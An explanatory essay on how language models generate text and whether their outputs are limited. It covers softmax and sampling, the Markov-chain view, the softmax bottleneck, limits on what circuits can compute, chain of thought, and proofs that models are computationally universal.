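# Are a language model's outputs bounded, and can it go beyond its training?

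## What does the claim say, and how does a language model produce text?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, computes how probable each possible next word is, adds one word and starts again. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Critics have long held that a program that works this way cannot go beyond what people have already written. In *Language models*, the computer scientist Vishal Misra (2025) claims that a model trained only on physics from before 1915, even with unlimited computing power, "will never derive Einstein's relativity." He argues that the theory needed a new conceptual structure, whereas a model can only work within an existing one.

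Other critics say a model is limited by its fixed list of words, its use of probability, or its inability to doubt. People often treat these as a single objection, but evidence against one may not affect the others. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how a model works.

### How a model writes

A small program first cuts text into tokens, which are the words, word pieces or single characters that a model reads and writes as units. English tokens mostly match words, while text in other languages is split more finely. In the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. The vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens that a model can produce. The context window is the largest number of tokens that the model can take into account at once, including the user's question, the developer's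 standing instructions, the earlier conversation and the part of the answer already written. The weights are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input into output.

For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a free-to-download model from the Chinese company DeepSeek (2026), has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and a context window of one million tokens. It has 1.6 trillion weights and uses 49 billion of them to process each token.

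Writing a token follows a set routine. The model replaces each token in the context with a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers (DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61), which multiply and combine the numbers according to the weights. Out of the last layer comes one score for every token in the vocabulary. Engineers call these scores logits. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, so a formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

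p_i = exp(u_i) / (exp(u_1) + exp(u_2) + … + exp(u_V))

Here u_i is the logit of token i, and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential of any number is positive, so every token gets a probability above zero, and the division makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose the context is "The kettle is on the" and, to keep the arithmetic short, the vocabulary has only three tokens: "stove" with a logit of 2, "table" with 1 and "shelf" with 0. The exponentials of these logits are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 66.5% for "stove", 24.5% for "table" and 9.0% for "shelf". The program then uses a random number to pick a token according to these probabilities, a step called sampling.

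Developers can adjust the probabilities with a setting called temperature, written T. The program divides every logit by T before applying softmax. The same three logits give these results:

| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stove | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| table | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| shelf | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

A low temperature widens the gaps and a high one narrows them, but the ranking stays the same. As T approaches zero, "stove" takes nearly all of the probability and the model writes the same continuation every time. According to *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the same textbook, always taking the top token produces generic and repetitive text. Sampling from the unadjusted probabilities produces weird sentences, because there are so many rare tokens that together they come up often, even though each one is unlikely.

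The new token then becomes part of the context, and the process repeats with the longer input. If the token drawn was "shelf", all later scores depend on a context that includes "shelf". The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from everything before it. Writing stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

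The weights stay the same through all of this. Examples in a prompt can still get a model to perform a task that is new to it, which researchers call in-context learning. But the examples change only the context and the intermediate numbers inside the network, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever the model picks up this way is gone when the conversation ends.

### How training sets the weights

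In pretraining, the first stage, a training program runs the model over an enormous body of text and has it predict each token from the ones before. The error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the kettle example, the error is 0.41 if the text continues with "stove" and 1.41 if it continues with "table". The training program then shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. If the next token was "table", this means raising the logit for "table" and lowering those for "stove" and "shelf". DeepSeek repeated this over 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific papers and other long documents. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, to explain the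 theory of gravity to a six-year-old. That is a reasonable continuation, since such requests often come in lists.

Developers therefore train the model further, first on instructions paired with good responses and then, usually, by reinforcement learning. The model generates its own answers, and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. In mathematics, a program can assign the reward by comparing the final answer with the correct one. Where no such check exists, developers use people's judgements of which of two responses is better. DeepSeek trained separate specialist models in this way for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, and then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Reinforcement learning leaves the routine of logits, softmax and sampling unchanged. It changes the weights, using the model's own attempts rather than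 the existing text that a base model learns from.

A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. Suppose a model is asked how many slices there are in two pizzas of 16 slices and two of 8. If it answers immediately, it has to get from the question to "48" in a single pass through its layers. If it first writes that two times 16 is 32 and two times 8 is 16, both results are in the context when it adds them. Developers used to elicit such chains by putting worked examples in the prompt, but they now train models to produce them by default. Longer chains can partly make up for a model's smaller size. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 284 billion weights, less than a fifth as many as the Pro version. When allowed to reason for longer, it did about as well as Pro on reasoning tasks but still did worse on tests of knowledge.

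### Four propositions in one claim

Against this background the critics' claim comes apart into four propositions, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

One reading of the claim is that a model has a fixed set of possible outputs. In the plain sense, this means that everything a model writes is a sequence of tokens from a closed vocabulary. A more ambitious version concerns what the outputs can describe. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) consider the uses of everyday objects. A brick can hold a door open, crack a nut or keep papers from blowing away, and nobody can list all its uses in advance, because new ones arise with new goals and new surroundings. Roli and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can deal with such uses, and that only living organisms can find and exploit new ones. Their argument is about every program that a digital computer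 can run, so it would cover language models. *Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) makes a related argument that an algorithm needs a well-defined space to search, but the features of the world that might matter in a given situation do not form a definite set. The ambitious version depends on whether a closed list of symbols also limits what the symbols can be about, which cannot be settled by counting the sequences a vocabulary allows.

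The next proposition is that a model picks its outputs by probability. Few would dispute this as a description of softmax and sampling, but what critics infer from it is disputed. They argue that training raises the probability of what people tend to write, and a new idea is something people have not written, so the model will give it a low probability and hardly ever produce it. Whether this inference holds depends in part on what "probable" means. It can mean that a sentence, or something close to it, appears often in the training text. It can also mean that the sentence is likely to follow a particular prompt, which is the probability softmax computes.

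Critics also say that a model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends on its training data, much as a curve fitted to points is constrained only where there are points. Some mean that a model fails on any input unlike anything in the data, which a single clear success would refute. Others mean only that it becomes less reliable as inputs get further from the data. Testing this weaker claim requires measurements at several distances, and it could be true for some kinds of task and false for others.

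The remaining proposition is that a model cannot question its own assumptions. Questioning an assumption can be as simple as objecting to a false presupposition, which is an untrue statement that a question takes for granted. It can also mean recognising that the usual answer to a familiar kind of question is wrong in the case at hand, or revising a written conclusion that later evidence refutes. Misra's example is an extreme case, because the assumption is a concept on which a whole science rests. The position paper *LLMs can't jump* attributes the supposed failure to a missing mechanism for abduction, which is inference from a puzzling fact to a new hypothesis that would explain it.

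Each of these propositions can be true or false independently of the others. A program that types random letters has a fixed set of outputs and picks them by probability, but its behaviour doesn't depend on training data. A model might solve unfamiliar problems very well and still accept every false premise in a question.

### The architecture and the training distribution

Critics who say that a model cannot go outside its limits may mean the limits of its architecture or those of its training distribution. The architecture is the fixed design of the computation: the number of layers, what each layer does with its input, the length of the context window, and the tokens in the vocabulary. The training distribution gives the probability of each text occurring in the source of the training data. Either can change without the other. For example, engineers could train one copy of an architecture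 on chess games and another on court rulings and get two very different models with the same design.

No computer can leave its architecture. A computer goes from one state to the next by a rule, next state = F(current state, input). This also holds for a program that rewrites itself, because the program is part of the state. If the program is p and its data is d, F turns the pair (p, d) into a new pair (p′, d′), which changes the program but not F. On an ordinary computer, F is the way the processor carries out instructions, and no instruction alters that. Random numbers don't let a computer leave its architecture either, since a random draw only selects among steps that the rule already allows.

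The philosopher Dean Rickles makes the same point about AI in *The ‘No-Jootsing Theorem’ and the Nature of Consciousness*. "Jootsing" is Douglas Hofstadter's word for jumping out of the system, the ability to step back from a set of rules and consider others. Rickles observes that a machine could change its rules only by following deeper rules, which would constrain it in turn. He thinks people can rewrite the rules of their own games in a way that AI has not yet shown. But he also argues that people face a hard limit, because nobody can survey a whole that includes themselves.

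In a language model, F covers the layers, the softmax and the sampling. Further training changes the weights, and a new prompt changes the context. Many models can also call other programs, such as a search engine or a calculator, and the results are added to the context as text. All of this happens within the design, so a language model cannot leave its architecture. The same is true of a pocket calculator or a weather simulation. Because this holds for every computer, it cannot explain why one would make a discovery and another would not. A more useful question is how much a given design can compute.

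A limit set by the training distribution would be different. To write out a derivation of relativity, the model in Misra's example would have to give enough probability, token after token, to a text unlike those it was trained on. No rule of its design forbids this, and the definition of a computer doesn't settle whether it would happen. Misra does hold the design partly responsible, referring to what "current architectures" can and cannot achieve. But the claim is about what this kind of design does with that body of text, so someone could in principle test it by training such a model.

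Going beyond the training data is also a matter of degree. Adding longer numbers than any in the data is a small step, programming in a newly invented language is a larger one, and proposing a theory that contradicts every textbook in the data is larger still. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it has almost no probability under the training distribution. They can construct such inputs, keep them out of the training data and count how many a model gets right. When the training text contains 33 trillion tokens, much of the difficulty is in making sure that an input is unfamiliar.

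## How many outputs are possible, and can every one of them occur?

Taken literally, the claim that a model has a fixed set of possible outputs is true and has been proved. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) showed that any model with a finite vocabulary and a finite context window is a finite Markov chain, which is a system that moves at random among a set of states with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

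### A language model as a Markov chain

The proof defines a state as the entire content of the context window. With V tokens in the vocabulary and room for K tokens in the window, there are V contexts of one token, V² of two, and so on up to V^K, which gives a finite total of V + V² + … + V^K states. Each token the model writes extends the context and so produces the next state. Once the window is full, the oldest token drops out. The next token's probabilities depend only on what is in the window, so the process is a Markov chain. The proof doesn't depend on how the model's layers work, so it applies to any model that predicts one token at a time from a limited context.

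A small example has two tokens, 0 and 1, and a window of three. It has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, one for each sequence of one to three tokens. From "01" the chain can go to "010" or "011". From "011" it can go to "110" or "111", because the leading 0 drops out. Every state has two successors, so only 28 of the 14 × 14 = 196 conceivable transitions can happen.

Zekri and colleagues also proved that such a chain has a unique stationary distribution, a set of probabilities over the states that stays the same after another step. In the toy case, the chain leaves the six states with fewer than three digits and never returns, so their long-run probability is zero. Any of the eight full states can reach any other in exactly three steps by writing out its digits. For example, the path from "000" to "101" runs through "001" and "010". Softmax gives each of those steps a positive probability, so ε, the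 smallest three-step probability between full states, is also above zero. If two copies of the chain start from different prompts, they have some minimum chance of landing in the same state in every three steps, and from then on they can use the same random numbers and stay together. The chance that they have not yet met shrinks towards zero, so the long-run probabilities cannot depend on the prompt. After n steps, the remaining difference is at most (1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1).

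When Zekri and colleagues trained a small network on 40 digits of this kind, its long-run distribution was concentrated on the sequences in the training data. The network reached this distribution in about 300 steps at a temperature of 1 and about 30 steps at 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at 0.2.

The theorem has almost no practical force for a real model, although a critic could read it as proof that a model always drifts back to its training data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a window of a million, the probability is divided among 10^5,000,000 full contexts, so ε is at most 10^−5,000,000. The bound doesn't guarantee that the prompt's influence has faded until the model has taken a number of steps with millions of digits, and answers end long before that.

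A model with a finite number of states can produce infinitely many texts. The toy chain can generate every sequence of 0s and 1s, of any length, including all 2^100 sequences of 100 digits. Its 14 states limit its memory, because a digit that has dropped out of the window no longer directly affects what comes next.

### Counting the texts

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows (10^5)^1000 = 10^5000 sequences of 1,000 tokens. The number of different texts is somewhat smaller, because a model can often write the same word either as a single token or letter by letter. But if the vocabulary includes 100 single characters, these alone give 100^1000 = 10^2000 different texts. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms.

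The finite set of 10^5000 sequences includes anything a person could type in 1,000 tokens, as long as every character has its own token or can be built from smaller ones. That includes any statement of a new physical theory that fits, and any description of a use for a brick that nobody has yet thought of. A closed vocabulary therefore does not stop a model from stating something new, so Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman's argument about new uses has to rest on whether a program could find them.

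The number of possible outputs isn't evidence of a model's ability either. Nearly all of those sequences are gibberish, and for every correct derivation there are vastly more versions with a mistake.

A language model cannot work by looking up stored continuations, because its training text contains only a negligible fraction of the contexts for which it must supply probabilities. For GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, Zekri and colleagues put the number of possible transitions at about 10^9632, while the training text had 5 × 10^11 tokens. The model has to use its weights to compute probabilities for contexts it never saw in training.

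### What the sampling method excludes

Because softmax never gives a token zero probability, every text has a positive probability after every prompt. *The Geometry of LLM Logits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a minimum probability for each token in the usual kind of network. These networks contain a normalisation step that keeps the numbers passing through the layers within bounds, so the logits are bounded too. If every logit is between −B and B, and the vocabulary has V tokens, each token has a probability of at least exp(−2B)/V. With B = 20 and V = 100,000, that minimum is about 4 × 10^−23.

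In 32-bit arithmetic, however, the exponential of any number below about −104 rounds to zero, so a token whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest logit has a probability of exactly zero.

A positive probability can also be far too small to matter. But a low probability for one particular text doesn't mean that similar answers are rare. If a model gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability of 90%, the whole text has a probability of about 10^−46, so even a typical long answer is extremely improbable by itself. Experiments have to measure whether a given kind of answer turns up within a feasible number of samples.

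Developers often give up the guarantee because rare tokens can make sentences strange. Greedy decoding always takes the top token, so each prompt has only one continuation. Each state in the toy chain then has a single successor, so the chain must return to an earlier state within 14 steps and repeat the same cycle forever. Its long-run behaviour can now depend on the prompt. For example, if the model always continues "000" with 0 and "111" with 1, a chain that starts in either state stays there.

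Truncated sampling is a compromise between always choosing the most likely token and sampling from all of them. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of leading tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The program sets the other tokens' probabilities to zero and rescales the remaining ones to add up to 100%. In the kettle example with p = 0.9, top-p sampling keeps only "stove" and "table", whose probabilities add up to 91.0%. Rescaling raises them to 73.1% and 26.9%, and "The kettle is on the shelf" can no longer occur.

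A text cannot occur if even one of its tokens is excluded. With 50 candidates at each step, a prompt has 50^1000, or about 10^1699, possible continuations of 1,000 tokens, down from the original 10^5000. Which ones are excluded depends on the prompt. After a sentence about a kitchen with nothing but shelves, "shelf" may well rank first among the candidates.

### The softmax bottleneck

Even without truncation, a model cannot produce every combination of probabilities. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, derived this limit from the way the output layer computes logits. The layers below it condense the context into a vector h of d numbers, where d is called the hidden dimension. Each token i has its own vector w_i, also of d numbers, which training sets and which is the same in every context. The logit is their dot product:

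u_i = h · w_i = h_1 w_i1 + h_2 w_i2 + … + h_d w_id

The logits for N different contexts form a table with N rows and V columns. This table is the matrix product H Wᵀ, where the rows of H are the context vectors and the rows of W are the token vectors. The rank of a matrix is the fewest rows needed to build all its other rows as weighted sums. Every row of H Wᵀ is a weighted sum of the d rows of Wᵀ, so the table's rank is at most d, however many contexts there are.

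Taking the logarithm of the softmax subtracts the same number from every logit in a row, which raises the rank by at most one. The table of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1. If the table of true log-probabilities for a language has a higher rank, no choice of weights gives the right probabilities in every context.

The kettle example shows the effect with d = 1. Let the token vectors be the single numbers 1 for "stove", 0 for "table" and −1 for "shelf". A context with h = 1 gives the same probabilities as before. For any h, the ratio of the probability of "stove" to that of "table" is exp(h), and so is the ratio of "table" to "shelf". The model therefore cannot represent a kettle that is on the stove 45% of the time, on the table 10% and on the shelf 45%, because the first ratio would have to be 4.5 and the second 1/4.5. "Table" can also never be the top choice, because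 its logit always lies between the other two.

The same thing can happen in two dimensions. Here are four token vectors, with D inside the triangle formed by the others:

```
                  A (0, 2)

                  D (0, 0)

    B (-2, -1)                  C (2, -1)
```

The logits for four choices of h are:

| Context vector h | A | B | C | D | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | A |
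| (−1, 0) | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 | B |
| (1, −1) | −2 | −1 | 3 | 0 | C |
| (0, −1) | −2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | B and C |

D's vector is the average of the other three, so for any h its logit is the average of theirs and cannot exceed the largest of them. Greedy decoding would therefore never output D. Ordinary sampling still could, with a probability of up to 25%, which D reaches when h is zero and all four tokens tie.

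### How much the bottleneck matters

Yang and colleagues suspected that this limit matters a great deal. In the models of that time, d was in the hundreds, while the vocabulary could be around 100,000. They argued that natural language should have a high rank because it contains countless distinctions that depend on context. For example, "north" is likely to come before "Korea" in a news article on international politics but not in a textbook on American history. They replaced the single softmax with a weighted average of several, which avoids the limit because the logarithm of a sum does not split into separate terms. On a standard collection of news text, the change reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer weights.

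Later work has mostly made the limit look less serious. Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, searched 150 models for tokens enclosed by others, like D. They found none in seven language models, including GPT-2, and some in 13 of 143 translation models. Nearly all of these tokens were rare fragments or garbled characters, and the translation models had other ways to write the same words. A token is much less likely to be enclosed when there are many dimensions. Grivas and colleagues expect no enclosed tokens among 10,000 randomly placed ones beyond about 30 dimensions.

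Godey and Artzi (2026) proved in *Lost in Backpropagation* that two dimensions are enough to avoid the problem. If all the tokens are placed at different points on a circle around the origin, none lies inside the polygon formed by the others, so each token is the most likely one when h points towards it. Lengthening h from zero raises that token's probability smoothly from 1/V towards 1. The true probability of the most likely token is always at least 1/V, so some length of h matches it exactly, or arbitrarily closely if it is 1. So for any d of at least 2, there are weights with which a model picks the right top token in every context and gives it the right probability.

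The theorem proves that such weights exist, but not that training finds them. The arrangement is also hardly practical, because with 100,000 tokens evenly spaced on a circle, the logits of two neighbours would differ by only two parts in a billion. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) is more reassuring about real networks. It shows that even a randomly chosen output matrix allows accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for fairly large m, though every matrix has a maximum m.

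*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) still presents the older view that the bottleneck partly impedes what models can express in practice, and cites both Grivas and colleagues and Basri and Jacobs in support. But Grivas and colleagues concluded that most practitioners need not worry about unreachable tokens, and Basri and Jacobs question whether the bottleneck significantly limits language models.

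A more direct test is whether real text needs a higher rank than models have. Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, took strings from the training data of the Pythia models, a family of open research models, and counted which tokens followed each string. If a model could represent any function, it would minimize its training error by predicting these frequencies. For 20% of a sample chosen to cover strings of different lengths and frequencies, the model's probability for any set of tokens was within 0.56 percentage points of the frequency in the data. For many other strings, the two differed widely.

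To test whether the bottleneck caused the gap, Izzo fitted the best logit table of rank 2,560, the hidden dimension of one of the mid-sized models, to the frequencies for about 84,000 strings. The table matched those frequencies far more closely than even the largest models did at the end of training. So the gap must have other causes, and approximating the observed frequencies took a lower rank than Yang and colleagues had supposed. But the sample is tiny compared with the roughly 300 billion predictions a Pythia model makes in training, and a larger table might be harder to fit.

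Godey and Artzi argue that a small d does harm mainly during training. The error signal at the output consists of V numbers, one for the change needed in each token's logit. To reach the lower layers, the signal passes back through W, which reduces it to d numbers. In five families of models, this step removed 95–99% of the signal's size. Godey and Artzi then trained eight models with about 2 billion weights that were identical except for the rank of the output layer, which ranged from 32 to 4,096. The rank-4,096 model reached the rank-32 model's final error after a sixteenth of the training text.

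They also invented a language in which every text is a single token repeated. Their theorem implies that weights suitable for this language exist for any vocabulary. A network with d = 576 learned the language when the vocabulary was small, but it failed at every training speed they tried when the vocabulary had 131,072 tokens.

### Low rank across whole sequences

The bottleneck applies to one token at a time, but Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, found a related pattern over longer stretches of text. They used a table in which each row corresponds to a history, such as a prompt, and each column to a possible continuation paired with a token that might follow it. Each entry is that token's logit after the history and continuation, shifted so that the logits for each context average zero. The output layer limits the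 rank to d for any single continuation, but each continuation could add d new dimensions, so the model's design would allow a far higher rank across 10,000 of them.

The measured tables were still close to low-rank. Golowich and colleagues examined their singular values, which give the strength of each independent pattern in a table, ordered from strongest to weakest. The i-th value was roughly proportional to i^−α, with α about 0.536 for the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo, an open model. The squared error left after keeping the first r patterns is the sum of i^−2α over the remaining ones. For an infinite table, this sum is finite only if α is above 1/2. A fixed number of patterns then achieves a given relative accuracy however large the table grows, whereas below 1/2 the number has to grow with the table.

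In an untrained version of a smaller OLMo model, α was about 0.374, so the low rank comes from training and is not a limit of the architecture. The low rank is also only approximate, because if the power law for the larger model held exactly in an infinite table, capturing 90% of the squared total would take tens of trillions of patterns.

Low rank means that a model's response to one prompt is close to a weighted sum of its responses to others. Golowich and colleagues found that these relationships largely held when they replaced the continuations with scrambled tokens, and that different models shared many of them. This is evidence of a strong regularity in how models respond to contexts, but low rank doesn't make any text impossible to output. A model whose table has rank exactly d is equivalent to a machine that stores d numbers and, for each new token, multiplies them by a matrix that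 depends on the token and its position. Such machines can still carry out nontrivial procedures, such as copying a sequence.

### Does every output have an input that yields it?

With unmodified sampling, any prompt can lead to any text, though the probability may be minute. Under greedy decoding, some texts may have no input that produces them. A function is surjective if every possible output has at least one input that produces it. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) proved in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that the layers of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, are surjective for almost all settings of the weights.

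In such a network, a layer first normalises its input, then applies some continuous function f, and adds the result to the original input:

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN stands for layer normalisation, which rescales a vector so that its length stays below a fixed limit. Because f is continuous and receives only vectors of limited length, its output is limited too, say to length M. An input x produces the output y if x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side is never longer than M plus the length of y, so it maps the ball of that radius around the origin into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, any continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point unmoved, and that point is the required x.

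A one-dimensional analogue is g(x) = x + 5 cos x. The added term stays between −5 and 5, so for any y, g is at most y when x = y − 5 and at least y when x = y + 5. Since g is continuous, it must equal y somewhere between those points. The argument extends to sequences of vectors, and it extends to a stack of layers because a chain of surjective functions is surjective.

The theorem assumes that someone can feed any list of real numbers into the first layer. A real prompt can supply only the vectors that belong to tokens, which form a finite set of points in a continuous space, and the proof doesn't show that the required x is among them. Jiang and Haghtalab say that the result does not directly apply to prompts. In a demonstration, they found input vectors for which GPT-2's last layer decoded to a 37-word sentence from a 2025 newspaper article, published years after the model was trained.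 They read the sentence off the final layer rather than having the model write it token by token from a prompt.

The result is also consistent with the softmax bottleneck. It means that the layers can produce every vector h of d numbers, but the model still computes the logits from h using the matrix W, and no h makes token D in the triangle the top choice.

For real prompts and greedy decoding, some outputs must be out of reach if the prompt is short. There are about 10^500 prompts of up to 100 tokens, each with one continuation, but 10^5000 texts of 1,000 tokens. Prompts that short can therefore produce at most one in 10^4500 of those texts. This limit doesn't apply if the prompt may be longer than the text, since it can then contain the text and ask the model to repeat it, though no theorem guarantees that the model will do so.

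## What can a model with fixed weights compute?

A model may be able to output the right answer without being able to work it out. Ordinary sampling gives every text a positive probability, including the correct solution to any problem, so a model can produce a solution by luck. Otherwise it has to compute the solution, and how much it can compute depends on whether it answers immediately or writes other text first.

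### One pass through the layers

DeepSeek-V4-Pro sends the context through 61 layers to produce the first token of an answer, whether the prompt asks for the capital of Peru or the 80,000th prime number. A longer prompt adds computation within each layer, but each layer processes all the tokens in parallel, so the number of sequential steps stays the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem. They proved that circuits of a fixed depth can do everything a transformer does in one pass, however long the input. Each gate in these circuits counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a threshold. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Their only assumption about the transformer is that the number of bits in each number inside it grows no faster than the logarithm of the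 input's length.

A single pass therefore cannot solve every system of linear equations, or decide for every logical formula whether some choice of true and false values satisfies it. This conclusion assumes that such shallow circuits cannot do everything an efficient algorithm can, a conjecture that complexity theorists generally accept. The limit also applies only to inputs above a certain size, which the theorem does not specify.

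*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measured where the limit sets in for small networks. The task is equivalent to following five cups through a series of shuffles, each made up of an even number of swaps. There are 60 such shuffles and 60 arrangements they can produce. The network reads the list of shuffles and has to give the final arrangement. Because the order of the shuffles matters, it cannot just count how often each one occurs. Even though training supplied the correct arrangement after every shuffle, networks that had to answer without writing anything down could follow about 8 shuffles with two layers, about 30 with four and about 110 with eight.

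### What intermediate tokens add

When He and colleagues trained four-layer networks to write down the arrangement after each shuffle, the networks solved the same task at every length tested, up to 128 shuffles. As in the pizza example, each pass starts from results already in the context, so it has to apply only one more shuffle. A model that writes a thousand tokens runs a thousand passes in sequence, and it can write more for a harder problem.

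The gain depends on what the tokens contain. When He and colleagues replaced the written arrangements with filler, accuracy fell to one in 60, the same as guessing. Filler gives the network more positions at which to compute in parallel, but no earlier results to build on.

How much a model gains also depends on how many tokens it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out what transformers can compute for different lengths of chain, where n is the length of the input:

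| Intermediate tokens | What the model can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only what circuits of fixed depth can |
| About log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Anything a machine with a fixed number of states can work out by reading the input once, such as the cup task |
| Any fixed power of n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the yes-or-no problems that an ordinary algorithm can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of n |

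The last two rows assume a small change to the usual normalisation step. They describe what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, but training may not produce that setting.

Large models also depend heavily on their chains of thought. In a study by He and colleagues, four open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights reasoned about competition mathematics, then had to answer after their finished chain was replaced with filler. On a standard set of 500 problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Shuffling the chain's sentences made almost no difference, since the sentence that stated the answer was still there. The experiment may overstate how much the chain contributes, because the models learned to answer after real reasoning, so a page of filler is unfamiliar input.

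### Turing machines and Lag systems

If a model may write any amount of text, can it compute everything that any computer can? The standard of comparison is the Turing machine, which Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table of rules gives the symbol to write, the next state and whether the head moves left or right.

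For example, a machine that adds one to a binary number starts at the rightmost digit. If it reads 1, it writes 0 and moves left. If it reads 0 or a blank, it writes 1 and stops. It turns 1011 (11 in decimal) into 1010, then 1000, then 1100 (12 in decimal).

A universal Turing machine reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape, along with that machine's input, and carries out the same computation. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure. So a system that can imitate one universal machine can run any program, given enough time and memory.

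A Lag system, which the logician Hao Wang introduced in 1963, is a simpler device that works on a string of symbols. At each step it looks at the first few symbols, finds the rule that matches them, adds the rule's output to the end of the string and deletes the first symbol. Here is a system that looks at two symbols at a time and has three kinds of rule:

- If both letters are small, add the first one to the end unchanged.
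- If a small letter comes before a capital, add the small letter to the end as a capital.
- If a capital comes before a small letter, add the capital to the end as a small letter.

Starting from "a b C d", it runs as follows:

| Step | String | First two symbols | Added to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b C d | a b | a |
| 2 | b C d a | b C | B |
| 3 | C d a B | C d | c |
| 4 | d a B c | d a | d |
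| Result | a B c d | | |

After four steps the letters are back in their original order, but the capital has moved one place to the left. If the letters are the cells of a tape and the capital marks the head, these rules move the head of a Turing machine to the left.

Moving right takes many more steps, because the mark has to travel left almost all the way round the string, and extra symbols have to record where it started. With a string of 100 symbols, imitating one step of a Turing machine takes 200 Lag steps if the head moves left and 980,400 if it moves right. When the head runs off the end of the tape, a rule lengthens the string by adding two symbols instead of one.

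### Running a universal machine on a language model

A language model that reads a window of text and adds tokens to the end closely resembles a Lag system. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) used this resemblance to show that an existing model can run any program. The researchers translated a universal Turing machine with only 15 states and two symbols into a Lag system with 2,027 rules and 262 symbols. They then gave Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 all the rules in a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before every input.

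At each step, the model received the system prompt and the next two symbols of the string, and replied with one or two symbols. A simple outer program added the reply to the end of the string and moved the window along by one symbol. Schuurmans and colleagues tested every rule, using greedy decoding with fixed random seeds, and the model applied all 2,027 correctly. Every step uses one of these rules, so the check covers computations of any length.

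Universality of this general kind is too easy to achieve to settle whether language models only stitch likely patterns together. Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, cite it as evidence that language models do more than this, and argue that a transformer is a programmable computer. But Schuurmans and colleagues also proved that a table listing which one or two symbols follow each pair of symbols can run any Turing machine, if the same outer program adds its outputs to the string. Such a table is about as simple as a next-word predictor can be. In the Gemini experiment, too, the model only had to look up the right rule in its prompt.

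### Untrained networks

In 2024 Schuurmans and colleagues conjectured that a language model is almost certainly a universal computer even before training. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, confirmed this for several kinds of small network. They fixed the networks' weights at random values. An untrained network cannot follow instructions in English, so they trained a codebook instead. One part translated each symbol of a universal Lag system, now reduced to 1,857 rules, into an input for the network, and the other translated the outputs back into symbols.

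They tried three designs from 30 random starting points each, including one built on attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens. Once the inputs and outputs were lists of 64 numbers, every run produced a codebook that let the network apply all the rules correctly. The codebook accounts for part of this success, because it was trained for these particular rules. But it translated one symbol at a time, so the random network had to combine the two symbols in each rule.

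Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training makes a model easier to program, because people can give it directions in ordinary language, but does not create its computing power. They repeated the original experiment on Llama 4, an open model, because Google had withdrawn the Gemini version and nobody could check the result any more. An automated trial-and-error search found a system prompt for all 1,857 rules.

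### How a finite network can be universal

These results are consistent with the proof that a language model is a finite Markov chain, because that proof concerns a model that loses text once it leaves the window. In the Lag system experiments, the outer program keeps the whole string, which can grow without limit, and the symbols the model writes come back into the window later. Similarly, a computer's processor is finite and depends on a separate memory.

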